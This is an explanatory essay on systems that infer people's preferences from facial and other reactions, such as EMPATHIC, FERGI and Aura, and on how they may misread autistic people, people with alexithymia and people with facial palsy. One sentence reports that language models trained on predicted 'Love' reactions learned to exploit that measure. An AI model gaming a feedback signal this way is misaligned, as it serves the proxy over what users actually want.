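# Autism, alexithymia and facial paralysis: when a person's reactions misstate what they want

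## From a reaction to an inferred preference

Some computer systems, here called reaction-based learners, infer people's preferences (what they want, or rank higher) from their spontaneous expressions. These expressions are any signs of emotion that an observer can detect in the face, voice, gestures or posture. Existing examples include EMPATHIC, which learned rewards from people's faces. The approach requires very little effort from the person, who need not fill in a form or press a button, but it depends on people showing their feelings in roughly the way the designers expected. Many autistic people do not show their feelings this way, and neither do many people with alexithymia (difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions) or facial palsy (paralysis of the facial muscles).

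Suppose a home robot starts opening a woman's curtains in the morning. She likes waking to daylight, but her face barely moves. The robot's camera detects no smile, so its software records that she does not care about having the curtains open, and within a week the robot stops opening them. The camera and the software both worked as designed.

### The chain and its weak points

A chain of steps connects the curtains to the robot's conclusion: event, appraisal, felt emotion, expression, the observer's reading, and inferred preference. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, draw most of this chain as a diagram of how ordinary people think emotions work. An outcome, together with a person's beliefs and desires, produces an emotion, which produces expressions and further actions. The learner can observe the event and the expression, but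 it has to infer the desire, which comes near the start of the chain.

An appraisal is the person's evaluation of an event against their goals. The learner can already go wrong here by picking the wrong event, or the wrong aspect of it. Perhaps a text message arrived just as the curtains moved, or perhaps the woman loves the light and hates the noise of the motor. Ong and colleagues point out that an observer appraising an event on someone else's behalf may consider different features from those that matter to the person, and may be mistaken about what the person believed and wanted beforehand.

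The appraisal then produces a felt emotion, whose strength need not match the strength of the preference. In gambling experiments that Ong and colleagues describe, observers expected a player's feelings to depend on how the winnings compared with the gamble's average payout, and they expected a shortfall to upset the player more than an equal windfall would please them. If real feelings work like that, a woman will feel very little on her two-hundredth morning of daylight, even though she would be quite annoyed to lose it. A learner that infers the strength of a preference from the strength of a feeling will underestimate how much people want what they have come to rely on.

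The feeling must then be expressed, and how it shows depends on the person's muscles, habits and company. Feelings of opposite valence (how positive or negative an emotion or expression is) can look the same. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites an experiment in which participants smiled during both a frustrating task and a delightful one. Theorists also disagree about how this step works. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes appraisal theories in which particular appraisals directly produce particular elements of an expression, so that the face would carry traces of the evaluation itself. That would help a preference learner, which is trying to infer how a person evaluates things against their goals, but only if the person's facial muscles can move.

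Then a person or software interprets the expression. Software commonly codes a face as action units, which are movements of single muscles or muscle groups, and assigns an emotion or a valence to the pattern. The same pattern can mean different things in different settings. A photograph in *Context Reconsidered* shows only a woman's face, and its emotional meaning changes at once when the viewer learns that she is Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open.

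Even if the robot correctly recognizes that the woman is pleased, it still has to infer what she wants. Suppose she smiles broadly one morning because it snowed in the night, but the robot attributes her smile to the curtains. It would then infer a preference about the curtains that she may not have.

### Running the chain backwards

A learner has to travel the chain in reverse, from a face to a want. The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory about how to revise a belief in the light of evidence. Start with how probable each possible preference seemed before the reaction. For each one, work out how probable this reaction would be if the person really had that preference. Multiply the two numbers. Preferences that would have made the reaction likely gain ground, and the others lose it. As a formula:

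P(preference | reaction, event) ∝ P(reaction | preference, event) × P(preference)

The upright bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to": the products still need rescaling so that they add up to one. P(preference) is the prior, the learner's belief before it saw anything. The first factor on the right is the reaction model, the learner's assumption about how probable each reaction is, given an event and what the person wants. (The formula in this short form also takes the event itself to carry no news about the person's wants. That is fair enough when the robot chose to open the curtains. It is wrong when the woman asked for it, because then the asking is evidence, and probably better evidence than her face.)

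Nearly everything in the curtain story turns on the reaction model. Suppose the designers assumed that people who like something usually smile at it. A still face is then improbable for a woman who likes daylight and probable for one who doesn't care, and the robot shifts towards indifference. Suppose instead they had assumed that this particular woman keeps a still face either way. Both products would shrink by the same proportion, the rescaling would cancel it out, and the robot would finish with exactly the belief it started with. It would have learned nothing from her face, which is the right amount. So an uninformative face does no damage to a learner that knows the face is uninformative. The damage comes from a misspecified model, one whose assumptions do not fit the person in front of the camera. (A worked numerical case comes later, once there is evidence about real faces to put into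 it.)

It helps to open the reaction model up, because it contains two links of the chain and not one:

P(reaction | preference, event) = Σ P(reaction | emotion) × P(emotion | preference, event)

The sum runs over all the emotions the person might be feeling. Ong and colleagues give a fuller version that includes the person's beliefs as well as their desires. The factor on the far right covers appraisal, which is how a person with this preference would feel about this event. The factor before it covers expression, which is how a person with that feeling would look. A learner can be wrong about either, and it can't distinguish the two errors from footage alone, because a woman who is delighted but doesn't show it looks the same on camera as a woman who is not delighted.

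Psychologists developed this mathematics to describe how people understand each other. In *Affective cognition*, Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) asked volunteers about characters in a gambling game. A Bayesian model closely tracked how the volunteers inferred emotions from outcomes, outcomes from emotions, and emotions from outcomes and faces together. The model did not include desires, though the paper mentions goals as a possible extension. In *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) modeled how people infer what someone believed and wanted from their reaction. In one scenario, a character puts a white powder into a colleague's coffee, sees the colleague live or die, and reacts, for instance with surprise. Participants judged whether the character had thought the powder was sugar or poison and whether she had wanted to do harm.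 They recovered the characters' desires in all the experiments but their beliefs in only some, and the model's predictions correlated with their judgments at .95 or above. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of model to predict emotions. Their model infers what a game-show contestant values from the contestant's choice to split or steal a pot of money, not from the contestant's face, and then predicts which of 20 emotions observers will expect the contestant to feel.

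A correlation of .95 measures how well a model agrees with a group of observers. It doesn't measure whether observers are right about a real person's desires, since the characters in Wu's scenarios had no desires beyond those in the script. Ong and colleagues note that Wu's model also assumes observers recognise the emotion perfectly, which leaves out the step that matters most here. Houlihan and colleagues say explicitly that they model people's intuitive theory of emotion and do not test whether it is accurate. This work makes a good case that people do something like Bayesian inversion when they watch each other react, but it doesn't show that their model of reactions fits any given face. A machine that copied human observers exactly would also copy their misreadings. Better data on how people produce expressions would help, but *From seeing to showing* describes a field that has put more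 effort into studying how people perceive them.

### Autism, alexithymia and facial palsy

Autism is a lifelong developmental condition. Autistic people's social communication differs from that of most people, and many have intense interests, strong routines and unusual sensitivity to light, sound or touch. Autism can affect how people express what they feel and how observers read those expressions. It can sometimes also affect appraisal, since morning light that pleases one person may be painful to another.

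Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. Psychologists generally treat it as a trait that varies in degree, and it occurs both with and without autism. It mainly weakens the link between felt emotion and the person's own report, a side branch that the chain above leaves out. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call self-report the most common measure that scientists compare with facial movements, and they name alexithymia among the reasons it can fail. So when a camera misreads a person with marked alexithymia, asking "how did that make you feel?" may not correct the error.

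Facial palsy is partial or complete paralysis of the facial muscles, on one or both sides. Some people are born with it, as in Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that usually paralyses both sides of the face and limits sideways eye movement. Others acquire it through a stroke, an injury or Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness that usually affects one side and often passes. The affected muscles can't fully show what the person feels, and when only one side of the face moves, observers also have to interpret an unfamiliar pattern of movement.

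These three groups overlap. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people than among others, although many autistic people do not have it, and an autistic person can get Bell's palsy like anyone else. People within each group also differ widely. Some autistic people have very mobile faces. Facial palsy ranges from a slight droop to no movement at all, and some people with it rely more on voice, words, gesture and posture to convey what the face cannot, which is called compensatory expression. So a designer cannot fix the robot by adding an "autism setting" or a "palsy setting" with its own reaction model, because no single model would fit everyone in the group.

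In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) suggested that emotion software may misinterpret the faces of autistic people and of people who have had a stroke or Bell's palsy. They also suggested that tools that infer emotion from intonation are likely to fail for speakers whose intonation is unusual, including autistic people. They offered these as hypotheses for others to test. They warned that collecting more inclusive data may not be enough, because a learning algorithm can treat members of a small group as outliers even when the training set includes them.

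### How far anyone's face can be trusted

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and concluded that faces are not a dependable guide to emotion, even in people without these conditions. They argue that inferring happiness from a smile requires four things. People must smile reliably when they are happy, and the smile must be specific to happiness. This pattern must generalise across situations and cultures. Finally, the inference must be valid, meaning that the person is actually happy, and researchers almost never test this.

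Measured reliability is low. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Durán and Fernández-Dols, covering 47 studies and 3,599 participants. The average correlation between the intensity of the predicted facial configuration and a measure of the emotion was .32, so about a tenth of the variation in one is associated with variation in the other. In studies that counted occurrences, the predicted configuration appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average, and in no more than 25% for any single emotion. The meta-analysts could not assess specificity overall, because most studies do not report how often people make the face without having the feeling. Field studies have found similar results. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, eight smiled with raised cheeks and creased eyes, which many researchers take as a sign of real happiness. All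 eight were interacting with somebody at the time.

If the expected expression is missing from about four in five emotional episodes, a still face is weak evidence of indifference in anyone, including the woman with the curtains. A robot that sharply changes its estimate of what a person wants when it sees a still face would then have a poor reaction model, even for typical users.

Some evidence does support inferring feelings from faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyses 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan, and finds that facial movements predict at least 12 dimensions of what people said they had felt, despite very large differences between individuals. A preference learner also needs less than the review was testing for. It doesn't need to tell fear from disgust if it can tell "liked" from "disliked",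 and it can learn its own patterns from data instead of relying on textbook faces. Happiness may also be one of the easier emotions to recognise. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers coded photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios, and happiness was one of only three emotions out of 13 that the actors portrayed with even moderate reliability and specificity. However, posing for a camera is different from reacting alone in a bedroom. Typical faces probably carry some usable information about what people like, but much less than most of us assume, and much of it depends on the situation.

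Most of this evidence comes from studies of healthy adults, so it provides a baseline for the groups discussed here but doesn't describe them. The remaining question is how much additional error they face, and of what kind. A judo fighter's smile depends on whether she has an audience, and a learner that watched her for long enough, both alone and in company, could detect this and correct for it. But with a woman whose facial muscles do not work, the robot errs in the same direction every morning, and more footage only makes it more confident. The definitions of autism and alexithymia don't establish whether people with either condition face an error that consistent, or in which direction it runs.

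## A robot that learned rewards from people's faces

Researchers have built a system that works much like the imaginary curtain robot. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict from people's faces whether something good or bad had just happened in a computer game. They then used its predictions to steer a simulated taxi and to grade the movements of a real robot arm.

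In the researchers' formal description of the problem, each person has a hidden reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each event according to how much the person wants it. The software has to infer these numbers from the person's reactions. The researchers wanted to estimate the software's model of reactions from examples instead of writing it by hand. This required people whose wishes they already knew, so they paid people to give them a reason to want something specific.

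### Paying people to care about a taxi

Seventeen people took part, mostly computer science students, with an average age of 20. Each watched three episodes of a game called Robotaxi, in which a yellow bus drives around a grid of 64 squares. The bus scores +6 for picking up a passenger, -1 for hitting a roadblock and -5 for hitting a parked car. Participants started with $12 in poker chips, spent $4 to lease the bus for each session, and then won or lost a dollar for every point it scored. At the end they exchanged their chips for a gift card. The researchers told them only that they were recording reactions for research, and didn't ask them to teach the bus anything.

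The researchers deliberately made the bus drive badly. After each collision or pickup, it selected a new target at random (passengers, roadblocks or parked cars), and occasionally it switched targets halfway. They guessed that people would react more if the bus seemed to be heading for one target and then turned toward another.

Everyone gained and lost money on the same scale, so the researchers could label each stretch of video with a number that the watcher presumably cared about. But this also means that all 17 people wanted the same things. The network learned what students' faces look like when they win or lose a few dollars. Using it to learn how people want their curtains would assume that they look similar when they are pleased with the daylight.

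### From a face to a ranking

Six of the researchers first tested whether they could infer the rewards from people's faces themselves. Each watched clips of all 17 participants alongside a disguised version of the game, with colored blocks in place of the objects, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. They scored their rankings with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, -1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 on average for random guesses.

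The six averaged 0.209, which means they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order, where chance would give 50%. The best scored 0.569 and the worst -0.176. Only the best did significantly better than chance after the researchers corrected for running six tests. Cui and colleagues take this person's success as evidence that the faces contain enough information to rank the rewards. That is reasonable, but all six had worked on the study, and most of them could barely rank the rewards from the faces.

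The exercise left them with seven gestures that seemed informative: smiling, pouting, raising the eyebrows, frowning, nodding, shaking the head and rolling the eyes. Two of the researchers then marked when each gesture started and stopped in the videos, without seeing the game. Frowns tended to go with bad events and nods with good ones. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but were not strongly linked to either kind of event. Reactions to losing one dollar and losing five looked similar.

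The network's input comes from OpenFace, a program that estimates facial action units and head position in each frame of video. The researchers subtract the person's average head position, so that only movement remains, and extract the rhythms that distinguish a nod from a shake. For each event, the network receives the measurements from a fixed window that starts at the event and ends at most a few seconds later. It outputs the probabilities that the event was worth +6, -1 or -5. It was also trained to predict the gesture labels, which can help when data are scarce. It receives no information about the game, which allowed the researchers to use it on a different task later.

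In the second stage, the software turns these probabilities into a belief about what the person wants. Three kinds of object and three values give six possible rankings, and the software starts by treating all six as equally likely. After each event it applies its own version of Bayes' rule:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(m)

Here m is a ranking, x is the person's reaction, q is the reward event and P(m) is the belief so far. Each ranking implies a value for whatever the bus has just hit, and P(q | x, m) is the probability the network gave that value.

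As a made-up example, suppose the bus picks up a passenger, the watcher nods, and the network outputs probabilities of 0.5 for +6, 0.3 for -1 and 0.2 for -5. Two of the six rankings make passengers worth +6, and the probability of each rises from about 0.17 to 0.25. The two that make passengers worth -1 fall to 0.15 each, and the other two fall to 0.10 each. A single nod changes the probabilities only modestly, so the software needs many events before one ranking becomes highly probable. Meanwhile, the bus drives according to whichever ranking is currently most probable.

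(Strictly speaking, Bayes' rule calls for the probability of the reaction given the reward, and the network supplies the reverse. Swapping one for the other does no harm if the three rewards were about equally common in the training videos. They probably were, since the bus selected its targets at random.)

### Results, and how much they depended on the watcher

The researchers first tested the network on one episode per participant that they had left out of training. It ranked the rewards in these episodes better than chance (p = 0.0024, so guessing would do this well about twice in a thousand tries). A version trained without the gesture labels also beat chance, but with weaker evidence (p = 0.0207). The network had already trained on other episodes from the same 17 people, so this test doesn't show whether it works on a stranger.

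The test used ten new observers. It was informal because the pandemic had started and the researchers had to recruit friends and run the sessions at home. The bus now updated its belief live, from each observer's face. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a bus driving at random. In seven, the most probable ranking at the end put passengers first, which is all the bus needs to drive well. Luck alone would put passengers first in about three sessions out of ten, so the network was getting some information from the faces.

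The other three sessions ended with a belief that would send the bus after roadblocks or parked cars. The belief became firm in only three of the successful sessions. Cui and colleagues suspect the results suffered because they did not pay these observers or let them practice driving first, and they may be right. But people at home with a robot won't earn money from its behavior either.

The network's accuracy also varied a lot from person to person, even though the participants were of similar age and background and watched the same game for the same stakes. When the researchers ran it on the clips they had tried to judge themselves, it mostly did badly on the participants they had found hard to read and well on the ones they had found easy. This suggests that the problem lies partly in how much people show, not just in the software.

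The result also depended on the software's initial belief. In a separate analysis, the researchers pooled the network's outputs from all participants and started the software with six different beliefs, some of them badly wrong. With enough events, it recovered the true ranking from four of the six. The hardest error to correct was a strong initial belief that swapped the two penalties, which makes sense if people look much the same after either one.

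The most impressive result comes from the robot arm. Fourteen of the participants watched it sort objects into a recycling bin. They earned $2 when it binned a can and lost $1 when it binned anything else. These movements lasted longer than the network's window, so the researchers had the network score each moment as positive or negative, then averaged the scores over the whole movement. They also averaged across participants. The resulting ranking of eight movements had a correlation of τ = 0.70 with the true ranking.

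Pooling probably explains a good part of that figure. If fourteen people all want the same thing, one person's puzzling expressions hardly matter, because the other thirteen people's reactions outweigh them. A robot that needs to learn what one woman wants done with her curtains can't pool her reactions with her neighbors', because it would learn what the neighbors want instead.

The researchers also trained networks to predict finer details from the faces, such as whether each action was the best one available or how surprising it was. None of these did better than always predicting the average. The researchers suspect this is because adjacent moments of video look nearly identical but can carry different labels, so the faces may still contain finer information. They could recover only a rough indication of whether something good or bad had happened.

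### What the design takes for granted

The EMPATHIC framework allows a separate mapping for each person, but Cui and colleagues tested a version that used one mapping for everyone. That version therefore interprets anyone's frown as if it came from one of the original 17 participants. If a person frowns when she is concentrating, the software will tend to count her concentration as displeasure.

The time window is also fixed. The researchers chose it because it worked best for their participants, who mostly reacted within a few seconds of an event. If someone takes longer to react, the software may miss the reaction or attribute it to whatever the bus hit next.

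All seven gestures are movements of the face or head. The framework could in principle use voice and hand gestures, but this study used neither, so it could not benefit from compensatory expression. People with facial palsy could still nod and shake their heads, and nods were among the more informative gestures. It's hard to say how much this would help, because the network learned to combine face and head measurements from people whose faces moved, and nobody has tested it on an enthusiastic nod from a person with a still face.

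Other researchers had already trained OpenFace on other people's faces. If it measures someone's face wrongly, the error carries through to every later step. The paper describes a correction for how a person normally holds their head, but not one for how their face looks at rest. The network could therefore treat a mouth that always droops on one side as a constant reaction.

The researchers anticipated some of these problems, warning that EMPATHIC may lead to unexpected behavior with observers whom the training data don't represent well, and that a given mapping may work better for some populations than for others. They suggest training on the specific person, which they expect to be more accurate and which may also protect underserved groups, but they did not test this. They also worry that companies could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent,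 and that people who know how the system works could fake reactions to manipulate it.

### Earlier systems

Earlier systems had used faces this way before EMPATHIC, but most fixed the meaning of an expression in advance or relied on people who were deliberately teaching. Veeriah and colleagues (2016) built a system that learned from a user's face which grip to select. Their preliminary results came from a single user, whom *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes as well trained. Arakawa and colleagues (2018) used an existing emotion classifier and converted each emotion into feedback by a fixed rule. Jaques and colleagues (2018) used facial feedback to improve a neural network that draws sketches.

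In a much larger study, Li and colleagues had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 72, train a character in a version of the Mario video game by pressing keys for good and bad behavior. They filmed everyone, and told some visitors that their facial expressions would also help to train the character. In fact only the keypresses did, because processing faces live in a busy museum was too difficult. The visitors who believed their faces counted tended to exaggerate their expressions, which made it easier for a model to predict their keypresses from their faces. Competition between visitors had a similar effect. In a later simulation, a character could learn from these predictions alone.

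So people are easier to read when they know that a machine is reading them, at least if they can exaggerate. EMPATHIC did not tell people what their reactions were for, so it lost that advantage, but the expressions it learned from were closer to spontaneous. It also learned from data what the expressions meant, whereas several earlier systems assumed that a smile meant approval. That would have been a poor assumption for the Robotaxi videos.

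### Newer systems

Since then, researchers have mostly moved from game characters to systems that generate pictures and text. In *FERGI*, Feng, Ma and de Sa (2023) filmed 33 people as they looked at pictures that an image generator had made from their own descriptions. They rated each picture and ranked the pictures in each set of five. A network used twelve action units to predict which of two pictures a person preferred, and it was right 59.35% of the time for people it had not trained on. Existing programs that score pictures without using the viewer's face were right 65.80% of the time when combined, and adding the face data raised this to 68.64%.

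Each facial movement was only weakly linked to liking. Lowering the brow was the best sign of dislike, with a correlation of about -0.18. Pulling up the corners of the mouth, the main movement in a smile, correlated at only 0.08 with a picture's rating and at 0.14 with how extreme the rating was in either direction. So a smile was a slightly better sign of a strong opinion than of liking the picture.

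FERGI handles still faces better than the curtain robot does. Feng and colleagues measure how far each action unit rises from its level at the start of the clip, so a face with an unusual resting shape doesn't automatically count as reacting. If someone's face barely changes between two pictures, the facial score has little influence and the prediction depends mostly on the other programs. Those programs were trained on large collections of other people's choices, so a person whose face doesn't move would be assigned the typical user's taste in pictures instead of her own, though that is better than being recorded as indifferent.

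The model that measures the action units was fine-tuned on recordings of 27 people and a second set of recordings of nine. Its creators describe these as among the largest and most cited collections with labels for how strong each movement is. Such small groups are unlikely to cover the range of faces that this kind of software will be used on.

A more recent system, *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026), changes what a language model writes while the user is still reading. A network estimates seven basic emotions from webcam video, and the software converts these into four states: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored. It keeps a running estimate of which state the user is in. If signs of confusion persist, for instance, the language model may switch to simpler wording or add an example at the next sentence. Aura therefore infers what kind of help someone wants right now, without building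 a lasting record of their preferences.

Twenty people, mostly students, tried Aura on short learning tasks. They averaged 73 seconds per interaction with Aura, against 93 with GPT-4o and 100 with the ordinary version of Llama 3, the model Aura is built on. They scored roughly 90% on the quiz afterwards with all three systems, and 11 of the 20 ranked Aura first. It isn't clear how much of this came from reading faces. Some of Aura's adjustments shorten or simplify the text, which might have saved time even if the software had made them at random, and the study did not test random adjustments.

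Schuchert and Holz had too little data on real users over time to build Aura's reaction model, so they had GPT-4o generate about 25,000 imaginary sessions and used those to estimate how each state tends to show up in the facial signal. Aura's interpretation of a real person's face is therefore based partly on how learners react in sessions that GPT-4o made up.

Other recent projects have used a general-purpose model instead of a specialized network, or simulated people instead of real ones. In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring*, Feng, Fleig and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of a student's action units to a tutoring model's prompt, without retraining the model. The tutor's replies became more responsive to the student's expressions, but the students were simulated and their faces came from an existing collection of videos. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026)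 compares how people and AI models describe someone working with a robot that hands over materials. In one handover that went badly, a human observer saw concentration with some concern and slight anxiety, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash described the same person as serious and neutral, without any strong emotion. This is a single example, and the description alone doesn't show which of them was right.

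*Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) found that models could detect repeated robot errors across varied interactions with the same person. The study did not test them on new people, which is a serious gap for anyone whose expressions are unusual.

Many researchers have used feedback other than facial expressions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, trained language models partly on a prediction of which responses would earn a "Love" reaction. Users give this feedback with a tap, but the models learned to exploit the measure, so the researchers had to balance it against other goals. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) rewarded a dialogue model with +1 when a simulated user expressed a positive emotion, 0 for a neutral one and -1 for a negative one. *Aligning Humans and Robots via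 Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used brain signals to train a simulated robot arm. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* advertises a voice interface that the company says learns from users' reactions.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked where 59 online workers looked and moved the mouse as they read answers from language models. A model that used this data correctly predicted which answer a worker preferred 64% of the time, compared with 55% for a model that used only the text. Reading habits differed sharply from person to person. The system doesn't rely on facial expressions, but the study required a minimum accuracy from its webcam eye tracker, which could exclude some people with Moebius syndrome, whose eyes have limited sideways movement.

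There appear to be no tests of these systems on autistic people, people with alexithymia or people with facial palsy. Cui and colleagues describe their participants' age, gender and experience with robots but don't mention autism, alexithymia or facial mobility, so readers can't tell whether any of the people whose reactions their network interpreted poorly belonged to one of these groups. Schuchert and Holz list people with facial paralysis or reduced facial expression among those whom Aura might misinterpret, but don't discuss the problem further. In 2019, Guo and colleagues had asked others to test for this kind of failure.

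## Moebius syndrome: what strangers infer from a face that does not move

Psychologists have repeatedly tested how well strangers read people with Moebius syndrome, but nobody seems to have tested how well a reaction-based learner does. The psychologists' results matter for software too, because people often label the videos it learns from. The syndrome also comes close to isolating one step between an event and the inferred preference, the step from feeling an emotion to expressing it.

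### A still face and a working voice

Moebius syndrome involves damage to the sixth and seventh pairs of cranial nerves (Zhang, Bogart and colleagues, 2022, *Web-based sensitivity training for interacting with facial paralysis*). Cranial nerves run directly from the brain instead of through the spinal cord. The sixth, or abducens nerve, turns the eye outward. The seventh, or facial nerve, controls the muscles that smile, frown and raise the eyebrows. If the facial nerve works on neither side, a woman can be delighted by a joke without her mouth moving at all, because the signal to smile never reaches the muscles.

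Other nerves control the voice box, tongue, neck and arms, so most people with the syndrome can change their pitch and volume, laugh, nod, lean forward and gesture. They can also say what they feel, although lips that don't close make sounds such as "b" and "p" difficult. According to Newswise's *People with facial paralysis more socially adjusted than previously thought*, the syndrome can also involve limb or hand malformations and a weak or malformed tongue, though therapy can mostly resolve the speech difficulties. Someone with several of these features has fewer ways to make up for a still face.

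A person who can't move her eyes sideways has to turn her head to look at something beside her. A program that detects headshakes, as EMPATHIC's does, might count some of those turns as disapproval.

### What people with the syndrome report about their lives

Bogart and Matsumoto (2010), in *Living with Moebius Syndrome*, gave online questionnaires to 37 adults with the syndrome and 37 people of similar age and the same gender without it. The two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression or satisfaction with life, though a stranger might suppose that someone who never smiles is unhappy. The adults with Moebius syndrome did report lower social competence. Among them, the degree of facial impairment had no significant relationship with any of the four measures. Kathleen Bogart, who worked on most of the studies described here, is a psychologist at Oregon State University and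 has Moebius syndrome herself.

In this sample, how little a person's face moved did not detectably predict how satisfied they were with life. But the sample was small, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. Bogart and Matsumoto also recruited through the newsletter and website of the Moebius Syndrome Foundation, whose readers may have more support than other people with the condition.

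A later survey by Bogart covered 112 people born with facial palsy and 434 who had acquired it. Oregon State University reports that people with facial palsy were more likely than the general population to experience depression and anxiety, especially if the palsy came later in life. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding, because that study covered only Moebius syndrome, while most people in the later survey had lost movement they once had. Observers will be wrong about many people if they assume that everyone with a still face is depressed or that everyone with one is fine.

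The social difficulties appear more consistently. *Quality of life and adjustment in children and adolescents with Moebius syndrome* (2016), which drew on 26 parents and 14 young people, also found specific impairments in social functioning. A questionnaire can't easily show whether such difficulties come from the person's behavior or from how others respond to an unfamiliar face.

These questionnaires measure how life is going over weeks or years. Their results are evidence against assuming that people with still faces are generally unhappy, but they don't show whether someone enjoyed the last five minutes. To find out whether observers can read a particular reaction, researchers had to study how people with facial palsy communicate.

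### Compensatory expression

Bogart, Tickle-Degnen and Ambady (2012), in *Compensatory Expressive Behavior for Facial Paralysis*, filmed interviews with 27 people with facial palsy, 13 of whom were born with it. Research assistants who did not know the hypotheses watched the interviews and rated how expressive each person was in voice and body.

People born with facial palsy showed significantly more compensatory expression. In The Conversation's *Facial expressions are key to first impressions*, Bogart explains that they used more emotion words, varied their voices more, and laughed, gestured and moved their heads and bodies more. They also talked more and spoke louder.

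The severity of the palsy made little difference to how much people compensated, so software cannot reliably decide how much weight to give the voice by measuring how little the face moves. Of two people with equally still faces, one may have spent forty years expressing her feelings through her voice, while the other developed Bell's palsy last month and still relies on facial muscles that no longer respond.

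Bogart found that people born with facial palsy cope better than those who acquire it later, according to Tufts Now's *Means of Expression* (2012). She suggests that they may adapt better because they go through early development with it. Long practice is a plausible explanation, and Bogart thinks that people who have lived with acquired palsy for many years may adapt well too. But the two groups had only 13 and 14 people, so some other difference between them could also have contributed.

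### What strangers make of it

The same three researchers then studied whether strangers pick up these signals. According to Oregon State University, about 120 people without facial palsy watched or listened to people with mild or severe palsy recounting happy or sad experiences, then rated the speakers' emotions. Some saw only the face, some saw the face and body, some only heard the voice, and others got other combinations.

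Observers rated speakers with severe palsy as both less happy and less sad than those with mild palsy. The speakers with severe palsy seem to have felt their emotions no less strongly than the others, so the gap probably comes from how they expressed them and how observers read them. A robot that underestimated feelings in the same way would infer that the woman was indifferent both when she enjoyed the daylight and when she hated the noise of the motor.

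The difference in happiness ratings appeared in every condition, including the one with only the voice. Listeners in that condition can't have been reacting to a still face, although the university attributes the result simply to missing facial expressions. Paralyzed lips may change the sound of speech, or part of what people hear as a happy voice may come from a smiling mouth. Either way, replacing the robot's camera with a microphone would not be enough to remove the error.

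Bogart writes in The Conversation that strangers rated people who used a lot of compensatory expression as happier and more sociable than people who used less, however severe their palsy was. She still calls the overall bias very large. Strangers were less keen to make friends with people whose faces moved little, and even clinicians with expertise in these conditions formed negative impressions. Parkinson's disease can also reduce facial movement, and *Stigma and social symptoms in Parkinson's disease* describes research in which observers took a less expressive face as a sign of coldness or detachment.

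Strangers also draw conclusions about character. For *Association of Facial Paralysis With Perceptions of Personality and Physical Traits* (2020), Parsa, Hancock and colleagues took smiling photographs of 20 patients with facial palsy and edited a copy of each to make the smile symmetrical. They asked 122 people to rate the pictures, showing each person only one version of any face. The table gives the average ratings.

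| Trait | Edited, symmetrical smile | Original photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.98 | 4.69 |
| Trustworthy | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| Attractive | 4.13 | 3.66 |
| Feminine or masculine | 5.18 | 4.98 |
| Aggressive | 2.99 | 3.02 |

All the differences except aggressiveness were statistically significant. The two versions showed the same person making the same attempt to smile, so the differences almost certainly come from the shape of the smile. Attractiveness fell much more for women (0.74 points) than for men (0.09), although only five of the patients were men.

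These drops are modest, and they come from still photographs, which leave out the voice and gestures that people with facial paralysis use to compensate. Eleven of the 20 patients had Bell's palsy and none had Moebius syndrome, so the raters mostly saw lopsided smiles, not still faces. A preference learner doesn't have to estimate how likeable its user is, so the risk is indirect. Someone who finds a face cold or untrustworthy may also label its expressions too negatively, and software trained on those labels would repeat the error.

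### A kinder impression or a more accurate one

Observers can therefore make two different errors, and a simple formula helps to separate them. Let *f* be how pleased a person feels, with negative numbers for displeasure, and let *r* be how pleased an observer thinks she is:

r = a × f + b + noise

The constant *b* is a general bias. If it is negative, the observer thinks that everyone with a still face is a little less pleased than they really are. The multiplier *a* measures how closely the observer's reading follows the person's feelings. If *a* is close to zero, delight and disgust look almost the same to the observer. The ratings of happy and sad stories suggest that severe palsy lowers *a*, while the judgments of character look more like the effect of a lower *b*.

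Raising *b* gives the observer a more favorable impression of the person. It doesn't help a learner decide between open and closed curtains, because it raises both readings by the same amount. To rank them correctly, the learner needs *a* to be large enough that the difference between the readings stands out from the noise.

Suppose a woman with Moebius syndrome enjoys five of the robot's ten actions and dislikes the other five. An observer who thinks she dislikes all ten is right about five. If a course on facial palsy persuades him that she enjoys all ten, he is still right about only five. He now has a much kinder impression of her, but he knows no more about what she wants.

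### Can observers learn to do better?

Bogart and Tickle-Degnen (2014), in *Looking beyond the face*, tested what they describe as the first training of this kind. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group learned about facial palsy and was advised to attend to the body and voice instead of the face. Another received the same education plus feedback on whether their judgments were correct, and the third received no training. Oregon State University reports that, of the 110 participants, those who had read the educational material consistently rated people with facial palsy as more sociable.

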